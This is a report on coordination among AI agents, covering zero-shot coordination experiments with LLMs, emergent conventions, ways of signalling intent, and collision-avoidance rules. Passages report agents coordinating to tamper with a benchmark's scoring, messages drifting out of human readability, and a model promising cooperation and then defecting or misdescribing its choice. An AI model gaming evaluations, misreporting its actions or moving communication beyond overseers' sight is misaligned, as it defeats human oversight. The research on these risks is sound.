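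In Hanabi, other-play treats the card colours as interchangeable, which raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an extra training task. Twenty people from a board-game club also scored higher on average with an other-play agent (15.75) than with a self-play agent (9.15), though each person played only one game with each.

Some private codes survive the relabelling. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by training agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, while still expecting sensible moves from then on. If the partner points out a green card, the agent learns only that the card is green. In theory, every training run then arrives at the same way of playing. Without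 conventions, these agents averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi, about 3 fewer than agents with the best private codes.

Both methods assume that developers have agreed on how to train their agents. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained with different implementations of other-play could play well together. In a game called Yokai, agents from eleven competent versions scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a negligible difference. This result is encouraging for developers who share a method, but one team wrote all eleven versions, and companies that build agents on different language models have not agreed on a training method.

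### Cat and Dog

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These agents don't need to be trained on a particular game, because they can read a description of it and reason about what to do.

The main test was Cat and Dog, a game from the off-belief learning paper. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to work out which. Alice can control a light on Bob's side of the wall, but the players have not agreed what it means. They share these rewards:

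| Player | Action | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bail out, which ends the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Bail out | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses correctly and the pair earns −5 + 10 = 5. If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability *q*, the pair can expect:

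10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

An arbitrary signal that Bob reads correctly half the time therefore earns 0 on average. Signalling beats removing the wall only if 20*q* − 10 is more than 5, so Bob has to read the signal correctly more than 75 per cent of the time.

Two agents that meet may often disagree even when most agents use the same code. More than about 85 per cent of all agents must use it for two random agents to agree more than 75 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for ships that usually turn to starboard.

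In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and considered the guaranteed 5, but then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 chose the opposite code. It called "light on = dog" the natural convention, reasoning that an active signal is a warning, and never considered bailing out.

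Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well when paired with itself. But when Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

### Results across nine games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the situation and chooses each move during play. A code agent writes a program in advance that covers both players' roles. The researchers told both kinds of agent that their partners would be independent and instructed them to aim for a high cross-play score.

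The table gives the share of games that ended in a serious failure, which in most games means a joint reward of zero or less. In the ten-round games, it means doing worse than the safe option would have. Each text agent played with a second instance of the same model. The code figures are averages over five models.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Text: Grok 4.1 Fast | Text: GPT-5.2 | Code: own program | Code: other models' programs |
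|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal an animal | 53% | 9% | 0% | 51% |
| Ad-hoc Conventions | Solve the same kind of problem ten times | 4% | 16% | 0% | 39% |
| Ad-hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but Alice cannot see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% | 9% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best code | 23% | 10% | 1% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
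| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 0% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a matching row and column | 34% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers whose numbers differ for each player | 2% | 2% | 38% | 12% |

The code agents show the self-play problem most clearly. In Cat and Dog, their programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with other models' programs, which is slightly worse than guessing. With only six programs per model, small differences mean little, but a drop of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

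Narrow Tunnel is the game closest to two ships meeting. Hayler and colleagues based it on a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If they swap directions, both try to enter the narrow part and neither can move. Each model described its rule as one that an independent partner would also arrive at.

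In Permuted Levers, the programs scored lower when paired with themselves than with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's program averaged 2.3 out of 10 with itself and 6.2 with the others. Its rule was to switch to the partner's lever if that lever had a higher number than its own, and otherwise to stay. Both players start on the lever they each see as number 1, so unless they match immediately, each sees the other on a higher number. Both then switch, which swaps their levers, and they stay there for the rest of the game. With five levers, they match at the start one time in five, which gives an average score of 2. A partner that stayed on its first lever would have been easier to match.

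Hayler and colleagues consider code agents more brittle than text agents, but warn that the two tests are not directly comparable. One exception is Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the code agents failed much less often.

### When wording helps and when it misleads

The code agents succeeded in Tiny Hanabi Fixed because they used the names of the moves. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and can play A, B or C. If both players play B, they earn a safe 8, which is what an agent that ignored the names would have settled for. Most of the programs instead matched the letters to the numbers in order, playing A for card 1 and C for card 2, and averaged 9.5 across models.

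The same habit lowered their scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only code that always earns 10 reverses the order, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used the code that the payoffs favored, while others assigned the letters in alphabetical order, and the average across models fell to 6.5, below the safe 8.

Schelling's focal point has the same weakness here as it had on the Mersey and the Thames. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models that find different things salient may fail to coordinate even though each is competent. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest (1.01) and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

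The language and labels used in the instructions can change how agents play. Several programs for Cat and Dog relied on "cat" coming before "dog" alphabetically. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that read a German description and sorted the words would reverse the code. When Hayler and colleagues translated the game for the text agents, Qwen3-14B became more likely to bail out as Alice. Relabelling the signals as a red or blue light made the GPT models more willing to remove the wall, although the payoffs were the same.

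They also told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used this to earn 10 every time. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and turned on the light regardless of what it saw. It acted as if the copy would understand, although it was not using a code.

### Stronger models are not reliably better

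Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy in Cat and Dog. They removed the wall when playing Alice, and bailed out when playing Bob if a light was their only information. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a far larger model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, did much worse.

Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention that did not exist. Newer models moved in the other direction. The table shows how often each one removed the wall:

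| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5. But even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Results differ so much between and within model families that there is no good reason to assume the next model will solve the problem by being more capable.

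One possible reason is that a clever agent can find an argument for almost any code. It may then take that argument as evidence that its partner will agree, when the partner could have found an equally good argument for the opposite code. The experiments by Hayler and colleagues cannot isolate the cause. The models may reason poorly about what a partner will believe, or they may fail to notice that no convention exists.

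### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a short text about how to coordinate and give it to all their agents. They call this a coordination-friendly definition. It contains general advice that an agent can apply to a game it has never seen, rather than specific rules such as what a light means or who goes first in a tunnel.

The hand-written version tells an agent to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To identify such a convention, the agent checks whether a different signalling code would work just as well, or whether two symmetrical players could swap roles.

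In Cat and Dog, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned exactly 5 in every game when given the written principles. Without the principles, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Worked examples of good coordination from other games raised that average to about 4.8, but one pairing still averaged −1. Each pairing played only five games, so the consistent results with the written principles are more informative than the exact averages.

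The text reduced the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, again with each model playing a copy of itself. Grok's failures in the Matrix Game fell from 34 to 3 per cent. But GPT-5.2's failures in Tiny Hanabi rose from 10 to 18 per cent, and Grok's on the Brittle Bridge rose from 14 to 30 per cent, as each player waited for the other to go first.

For code agents from different models, failures in Cat and Dog fell from 51 to 1 per cent, but results in most other games improved little. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the text lowered the average score from 9.5 to 7.1 by discouraging the alphabetical code that nearly all the programs had shared.

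The team also used software to search for better principles. A language model proposed changes to the text, and the search kept a version if programs revised to follow it did well in cross-play. The winning text was about a third as long as the hand-written one. It advises an agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations its partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

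The search used only code agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast, and only in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting text still helped Grok as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, and it gave modest gains when programs from different models played together. For the other models tested, it did not improve cross-play between programs from the same model. Neither version raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

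### The cost of always playing safe

The hand-written principles also made agents give up on conventions they could have formed during the game. In Ad-hoc Conventions, Alice and Bob face the same kind of choice for ten rounds. Revealing the answer every time earns 5 per round, or 50 in total.

A pair with no agreed code can do much better than that. In the first round, Alice sends a signal, and Bob bails out for 0.5 and then sees the right answer. Because there are only two signals and two answers, this one example settles the code. They then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5.

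Without the written principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 in this game and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both scored exactly 50, so the principles eliminated the failures but also removed nearly half the reward. Hayler and colleagues think that too much caution is better than a confident mistake, which is reasonable when agents meet once and a misreading does serious harm. The argument is weaker for two agents that will work together all day and can tolerate one awkward first round. Off-belief learning would have the same drawback, since an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random cannot learn a code from them.

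### Finding out what a partner can do

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) take the opposite approach in *ConventionPlay* and train an agent to work with conventions. The agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and, if there are several, lead it to the best one.

The first of three training stages uses self-play to produce agents that each follow one fixed convention, and groups together those that get similar results with the same partners. The second stage trains agents that can adapt to some of these conventions but not all. The third trains the main agent with partners of both types. Because the main agent cannot tell at first which type it has met, it learns to try a better convention for a few moves and to adopt the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

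They tested this in a repeated matching game, a task in which two agents meet at one of several landmarks, and a simulated manufacturing job. These are the normalised scores when every convention had a different value, for the version of ConventionPlay that did best overall:

| Task | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching game | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
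| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Manufacturing | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The large difference in the manufacturing task arose because other agents often got stuck waiting for their partners to commit. In the matching game, when the partner would not adapt, ConventionPlay spent three to six moves trying to get it to switch, while most other methods adapted to the partner within three.

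Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gained 10 to 50 per cent overall with adaptive partners and lost 0 to 5 per cent with fixed partners. The loss was larger when only some of the manufacturing conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay then scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. All the partners were programs, and each task had only a handful of conventions, most of which the agent had practised. The method also needs time for a few failed attempts, but in Cat and Dog a single wrong guess loses 10 points and ends the game.

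### Conventions that emerge in groups of language models

Language models can also develop a convention without anybody designing one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

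Every group settled on one letter, and for three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. The choice of letter was often not random, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. In a game with the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting and about 56 per cent by the third, because they responded differently to a mixed history depending on which letter came first. Further meetings amplified the difference until M became the convention, an effect that a developer testing a single agent would have missed.

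Some of these conventions were easy to overturn. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the group. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. At the low end, a single agent was enough in a group of 48.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that how easily a convention can be overturned also depends on who meets whom. They simulated large populations using recorded response patterns from four models. In networks of 10,000 agents where a few had many contacts, about 3 per cent of the agents could typically overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, compared with 16 per cent if they were placed at random.

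In rare cases, the network changed which convention the agents settled on. With GPT-4o's response patterns and a choice between the words "tall" and "short", agents settled on "tall" at least 99.5 per cent of the time when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" at least 94.5 per cent of the time when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Two companies could therefore deploy the same model and end up with opposite conventions if their agents were connected differently.

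In both studies, every group consisted of copies of one model, so the studies show how a convention can form in a large-scale version of self-play. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave groups of different models to future work.

### From small games to deployed agents

Hayler and colleagues describe success in their games as necessary but not sufficient for reliable coordination in the real world. The games are good at exposing faults. An agent that invents a code in Cat and Dog was given the rules, the payoffs and a safe alternative, so a lack of information cannot explain its mistake.

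The failure rates do not carry over to deployed agents, though. The researchers chose games in which strangers are likely to misunderstand each other, and nobody knows how often real tasks have that structure. Most of the evidence on text agents from different models also comes from three games, including Cat and Dog. And deployed agents can usually send each other messages, which these players could not do. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark.

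Talking makes coordination much easier, but it may not be enough. In Cat and Dog, Alice has a free and perfectly reliable signal, but the pair fails because they haven't agreed what it means. Ordinary language settles most meanings in advance, but not everything a speaker expects the listener to infer.

That caused a failure in the small version of Hanabi, where the pair had one life. GPT-5.2 held two cards of rank 1, a useless duplicate and a newer card it could safely play. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to draw attention to the newer card. The hint was true of both cards, and GPT-5.2 understood it but also assumed, as many experienced human players do, that a partner never points to a useless card. It played the older card, the duplicate, and the game ended with a score of zero.

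## Making AI agents' intentions readable to people and other agents

In the Hanabi game that ended with a score of zero, Gemini 3 Pro's hint was true, but GPT-5.2 still had to guess which action the hint was meant to prompt. An AI agent can make its intentions easier to read by choosing actions that reveal its goal, sending a message before it acts, or recording its current plan where others can look it up. Each of these methods takes some effort and can mislead.

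### Actions that reveal a goal

Suppose two agents have to collect apples together on a grid, and only the leader knows which apple comes next. One apple is three squares north and two squares east of the leader, and another is three north and two west. If the leader goes north first, the follower learns nothing for three moves. If it goes east first, the follower can rule out the western apple immediately. The clearer route is just as short, at five moves, but in other layouts the leader has to take a longer path to avoid the wrong apples.

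Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether the longer path is worth taking. They compared a direct leader, which learned to finish the task as fast as possible, with a clear leader, which learned to choose moves that an observer would link to the right target. The clear leader used a version of the legibility measure from robotics that scores each move separately instead of the whole path. Both leaders worked with the same follower, which had to infer each target from the leader's moves.

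In the foraging task, the pair collected six food items that neither agent could lift alone. In the pursuit task, two hunters had to surround seven prey, which kept as far from the hunters as they could. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 foraging games and 200 pursuits with each leader on each size of grid:

| Task and grid | Steps to finish, direct leader | Steps to finish, clear leader | How much sooner the follower identified each target |
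|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5×5 | 39 | 38 (no reliable difference) | Up to 1 step |
| Foraging, 8×8 | 55 | 54 (no reliable difference) | Up to 1 step |
| Foraging, 10×10 to 20×20 | – | Reliably fewer | About 8 to 17 steps |
| Pursuit, 10×10 | 113 | 90 | About 1 to 2.5 steps |
| Pursuit, 15×15 | About 135 | About 135 | About 1 to 2.5 steps |
| Pursuit, 20×20 | About 315 | About 315 | No difference |

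The clear leader also saved time on the 6×6 and 7×7 foraging grids. Faria and colleagues report that followers identified targets significantly faster on every foraging grid, but the p-value for the smallest grid (0.08) is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The 15×15 pursuit is the most useful case for a designer. The follower understood the leader sooner, yet the team finished no faster, so the clearer route probably added about as much time as the early understanding saved. Unlike food, prey keep moving while the leader takes a detour. Faria and colleagues suggest that a direct leader gives the prey less chance to cluster, though they did not test this. They also warn that clear behaviour could help opponents. The experiment could not test this risk, because the prey reacted only to the hunters' positions and did not try to infer their target.

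Revealing actions can mislead an observer whose list of possible goals is incomplete. The followers knew every possible target. If a leader were heading for a charging point not on the list, the follower would still pick whichever apple best fitted its movements, and might become more confident with each step. The *Adarte*'s pilot made a similar mistake with the Dover ferry. An agent that knows how others interpret its movements could also mislead them on purpose, by starting towards one target and then switching.

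### Messages sent before acting

An agent can send a message before it moves, and can use it to report things that its movement does not show, such as a fault. But the receiver has to know what the message means. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes a trade-off between small and large vocabularies. A few fixed signals can have exact meanings, but they cannot express much, and a receiver who learned a different version will misread them. A broad language can explain more, but the two sides may have to talk for a while before they mean the same things by it.

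Burgess defines a promise as an intention that an agent shares, and argues that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. If an agent says "I will go first and you will wait", the first part is therefore a promise, but the second is a guess unless the other agent agrees to wait.

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared a small vocabulary with a richer one on the same wheeled robot. The robot signalled either with a strip of coloured lights or through a small humanoid figure that spoke, gestured and turned its head. The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and demonstrated the robot to 139 visitors at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. After each message, participants chose its meaning from six options.

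| Message | Lights | Correct | Humanoid figure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | White, flashing twice a second | 39% | Waves and asks for assistance | 85% |
| Turn | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | 33% | Turns its head, points and says "Turning left" | 77% |
| Fault | Red, pulsing once a second | 77% | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and announces an error | 91% |
| Blocked path | Red, pulsing once a second | 77% | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 54% |

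People understood the red light fairly well because they already associate red with trouble. The sweeping yellow light imitated a car's indicator, but most people did not recognise it on a robot. People may therefore need to be taught a road convention again when it is used elsewhere.

The scoring may explain part of the lights' apparent advantage when the path was blocked. The possible answers did not include a blocked path, so the correct choice was that an error had occurred. Someone who heard the figure ask for help could reasonably have chosen instead that the robot wanted attention. When the figure pointed without speaking, only 28 per cent chose the error. The red light was also the same for a fault and a blocked path, so people who read it correctly still did not know whether to call a technician or move a box.

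The result for turns has a limitation that matters more for safety. The answer options let participants say that the robot was announcing a turn, but not which way. Some of the 77 per cent who recognised a turn might still have misjudged its direction and stepped into the robot's path, because the robot's left is on the right of a person facing it.

Overall accuracy fell from 65 per cent online to 35 per cent in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles as causes. The two groups were also made up of different people, and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, so physical presence may not account for the whole drop. Still, a developer who tested these signals only on video would have expected them to work much better than they did in the museum.

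An experimenter triggered every signal by remote control, so the study measured whether people understood the messages, not whether a robot's own software would send the right one. Speech also takes time and helps only people who can hear it and know the language.

### A shared record of current plans

A message reaches whoever is listening when the agent sends it. Agents that arrive later can still read a record, and software can search the record for conflicts between agents that never contacted each other.

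*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a record of this kind for factories and similar sites, where separate programs may schedule production, manage energy and direct vehicles. These programs can set contradictory goals without detecting the conflict. A goal can also remain active after the reason for it has gone, as when a machine keeps working on a cancelled order.

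Their proposal sits between the people or agents that set goals and the controllers that run the machines. An intention goes through these steps:

1. An agent or operator states a goal in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the statement into a record of the goal, the general strategy, the requirements and the circumstances in which it applies. The model can use only terms from a fixed, formal vocabulary.
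3. Rule-based software compares the record with every active intention. It reports a conflict if two intentions need the same resource at overlapping times under limits that cannot both hold.
4. The system explains the conflict and may suggest a change, which a person or the responsible agent can accept or reject.
5. When circumstances change, the intention can be updated, replaced or retired. The store keeps old intentions as history.

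The system only advises, so it does not settle who must yield.

Markaj and colleagues tested one simulated conflict. A production scheduler's intention was to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would draw about 92 per cent of peak electrical load. An energy manager's intention was to keep the load below 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. When the second intention was registered, the software detected the 12-point excess and suggested delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its demand. In the simulation, the delay kept the load within the limit.

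The test shows that the steps can work together when both statements contain clear numbers and times. It does not show how often the language model misreads a goal or the software misses a conflict, and it did not include retiring an intention. Each site would also need someone to add its own equipment and products to the vocabulary.

A shared record can look authoritative even when it is wrong. The language model may misinterpret a goal, and a step for the operator to confirm its interpretation is planned but not yet available. If two agents register at the same time, each may finish checking for conflicts before the other's record appears, so neither finds the conflict. Markaj and colleagues list simultaneous access and verifying which agent made an entry among the problems still to solve.

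The system also cannot yet compare what an agent declares with what it does. If the scheduler registered a batch at 75 per cent of peak load and then drew 92 per cent, the record would show no conflict. An outdated route on a ship's chart causes the same problem.

### Codes that people cannot read

Agents that frequently exchange plans have a reason to shorten their messages. If two delivery robots use only eight plans, a single digit can replace "I will wait until you have crossed the bridge". The robots lose no information, but a supervisor needs the current list of codes to understand them.

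*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "legibility collapse" for the extreme outcome, in which agents' messages drift so far from ordinary language that people cannot interpret them without special tools. This may happen simply because agents keep whatever formats work, even if they are not hiding anything. On the open internet, nobody is responsible for keeping the messages readable, and the loss can be so gradual that audits stop working before anyone notices.

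Compressed signals, new conventions and shorthand for particular roles make coordination more efficient but harder for people to follow. Reid and colleagues take this tension from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), which also describes a more extreme possibility. Some AI models can reason by passing along their internal numerical states instead of words. If separate agents exchanged those states directly, people could not read the channel even at the start. The paper raises this as an open question and does not report a deployed system that does it.

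There is better evidence that artificial codes can differ from human language. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that when neural networks develop codes through repeated interaction, their messages often have unusual lengths or build meanings from parts differently than human language does. But those networks typically had to invent a code, whereas agents based on language models begin with human language. The findings show where pressure for efficiency could lead, but they provide little evidence of how quickly today's agents would develop such codes.

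Reid and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses illegible reasoning after training for performance. That discussion concerns one model's own reasoning, so it is indirect evidence about messages between agents.

Regular contact with people may slow the drift. The same review describes work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which people and language models communicating with each other could produce more human-like vocabularies than language models communicating only among themselves.

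Two agents can coordinate well without understanding each other. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes signalling games that record separately whether agents coordinate and whether they interpret the signals in the same way. For example, one warehouse robot might send "7" to mean "fragile", while its partner has learned that "7" means "use the slow lane". They will work together well while the slow lane is open, but if it closes, the partner will take a box of glass down the fast lane because it doesn't know that "7" means the box is fragile.

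Reid and colleagues suggest that agents with unreadable working formats should attach a justification, written for people and in a fixed form. The agents can then keep using their efficient code while a supervisor has something to check, but Reid and colleagues warn that the justification may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

### Whether agents do what they declare

Messages and shared records help only if agents then act on them. There is encouraging evidence that agents do so for their next move, but much weaker evidence for a plan of several steps.

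In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em poker and labelled their decision before making each move. The move contradicted the label in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But DeepSeek-Reasoner supplied a usable label in only 62 per cent of its responses. The models gave the label and the move in the same response, so nothing could happen in between to change the plan.

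When Wang used a simple program instead of the label to extract the decision from the models' written reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 26 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Gemini. The program often picked a move that the model had mentioned but then rejected. Another agent that skimmed the reasoning could make the same mistake.

A stated rule predicted behaviour less reliably than a stated move. In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, and the rule it would apply. In 218 of 1,928 decisions, it gave reasonable numbers and the correct rule but announced a move that the rule did not support. All but one of these moves were too cautious. In one hand, it estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning when it needed only about 17. The rule it restated required a raise, but the model called, so an opponent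 relying on the rule would have predicted the wrong move.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested longer plans. Three models wrote plans for software repairs, tasks on websites and simulated household tasks, then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as keeping the plan if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between.

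| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The models kept longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept 36 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because each added step is another chance to fail. But an agent with a 90 per cent chance of keeping each step would complete a five-step plan 59 per cent of the time and a ten-step plan 35 per cent of the time, a smaller drop than the models showed.

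These figures are rough. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the household runs and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic checker's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35. So it can be hard to tell whether an agent has kept its plan, even with the full record.

Departing from a plan is often sensible. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48 per cent of the household tasks but kept its plan in only 27 per cent of runs, so it apparently succeeded without following the plan in at least about a fifth of runs. This is fine when an agent works alone, but it would cause problems for a partner that had arranged its own work around a step the agent skipped.

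Developers can make software enforce the plan, but the most effective method was hard for a partner to use. The software tried several complete plans and kept the best result, so a partner could not have known beforehand which plan would count. This method raised DeepSeek-V4's success in the household tasks to 92 per cent, partly because it allowed more attempts. With one fixed plan, which a partner could read in advance, success was 56 per cent, and the agent finished every step within its limit in only 59 per cent of tasks.

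Agents can also describe their own choices wrongly. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports exchanges from a game in which two agents choose whether to cooperate. In one, Claude proposed mutual cooperation, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. Gemini and GPT-5.5 followed through in other exchanges. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each behavior occurs.

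*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their deployment does not allow them to do. For example, an assistant might offer to check a delivery tomorrow, although nothing will start it running again. The assistant has wrongly predicted its own behavior rather than changed its mind or hidden anything. The software around it could catch this error by checking each promise against the agent's tools and schedule.

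A plan may also stop influencing an agent that still has it in its record. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) tests for this by asking an agent for a plan, replaying the same run with that exchange removed, and comparing the model's internal states in the two runs. The plan is hard to remove completely from the replay because the agent's later replies can repeat parts of it.

How reliable a declaration needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The payoffs in Cat and Dog required a signal to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The labelled poker moves would easily meet that threshold, but none of the twelve averages for whole plans would. A partner may need only one step of a plan to hold, so the averages can overstate the risk. Even so, they are a reason to prefer agents that declare their next step in a fixed form and update it often over agents that publish a long plan once.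 A shared record could give each declaration an expiry time and flag any action that contradicts it, but flagging would require the comparison of declarations with actions that Markaj and colleagues have yet to build.

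## Rules that assign duties among software agents

When an agent declares its plan, others can foresee a conflict, but they also need to know which agent must change its plan. Collision rules settle this for ships at sea, and several of their provisions have plausible counterparts in software. The idea has been tested longest in aircraft, whose computers have assigned each other opposite manoeuvres since the 1990s.

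### How two aircraft avoid both choosing to climb

Large aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence in case air traffic controllers fail to keep them apart. It estimates the time left before the closest point of approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds are left and advises them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds.

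If both aircraft climbed, the advisories could cause the collision. The two computers therefore exchange messages once a second, and each chooses its direction in this order:

1. If the other aircraft has already sent its choice, take the opposite.
2. If not, predict the result of a climb and of a descent, choose the better one (preferably without crossing the other's height), and send a message restricting the other aircraft to the opposite direction.
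3. If both aircraft chose at the same moment and picked the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses.

The address works as a tie-break, although it has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb. No two aircraft should share an address, and both computers have both addresses, so they will select the same aircraft as the one that must reverse. The ships' collision rules have no such final step to settle the matter when two officers each feel sure that their ship is the stand-on vessel.

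### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone aboard died, 69 people on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident summary by the US aviation regulator. Germany's accident investigators found no sign of a TCAS fault on either aircraft. They reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

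| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear |
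| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the other aircraft, so TCAS instructed it to descend and did not need the tie-break. At this height TCAS is designed to provide a vertical gap of at least 600 feet. If both crews had reacted in five seconds and followed their instructions at 1,500 feet per minute, the response assumed in TCAS's design, they could have opened that gap in less than 20 seconds, well before the aircraft met.

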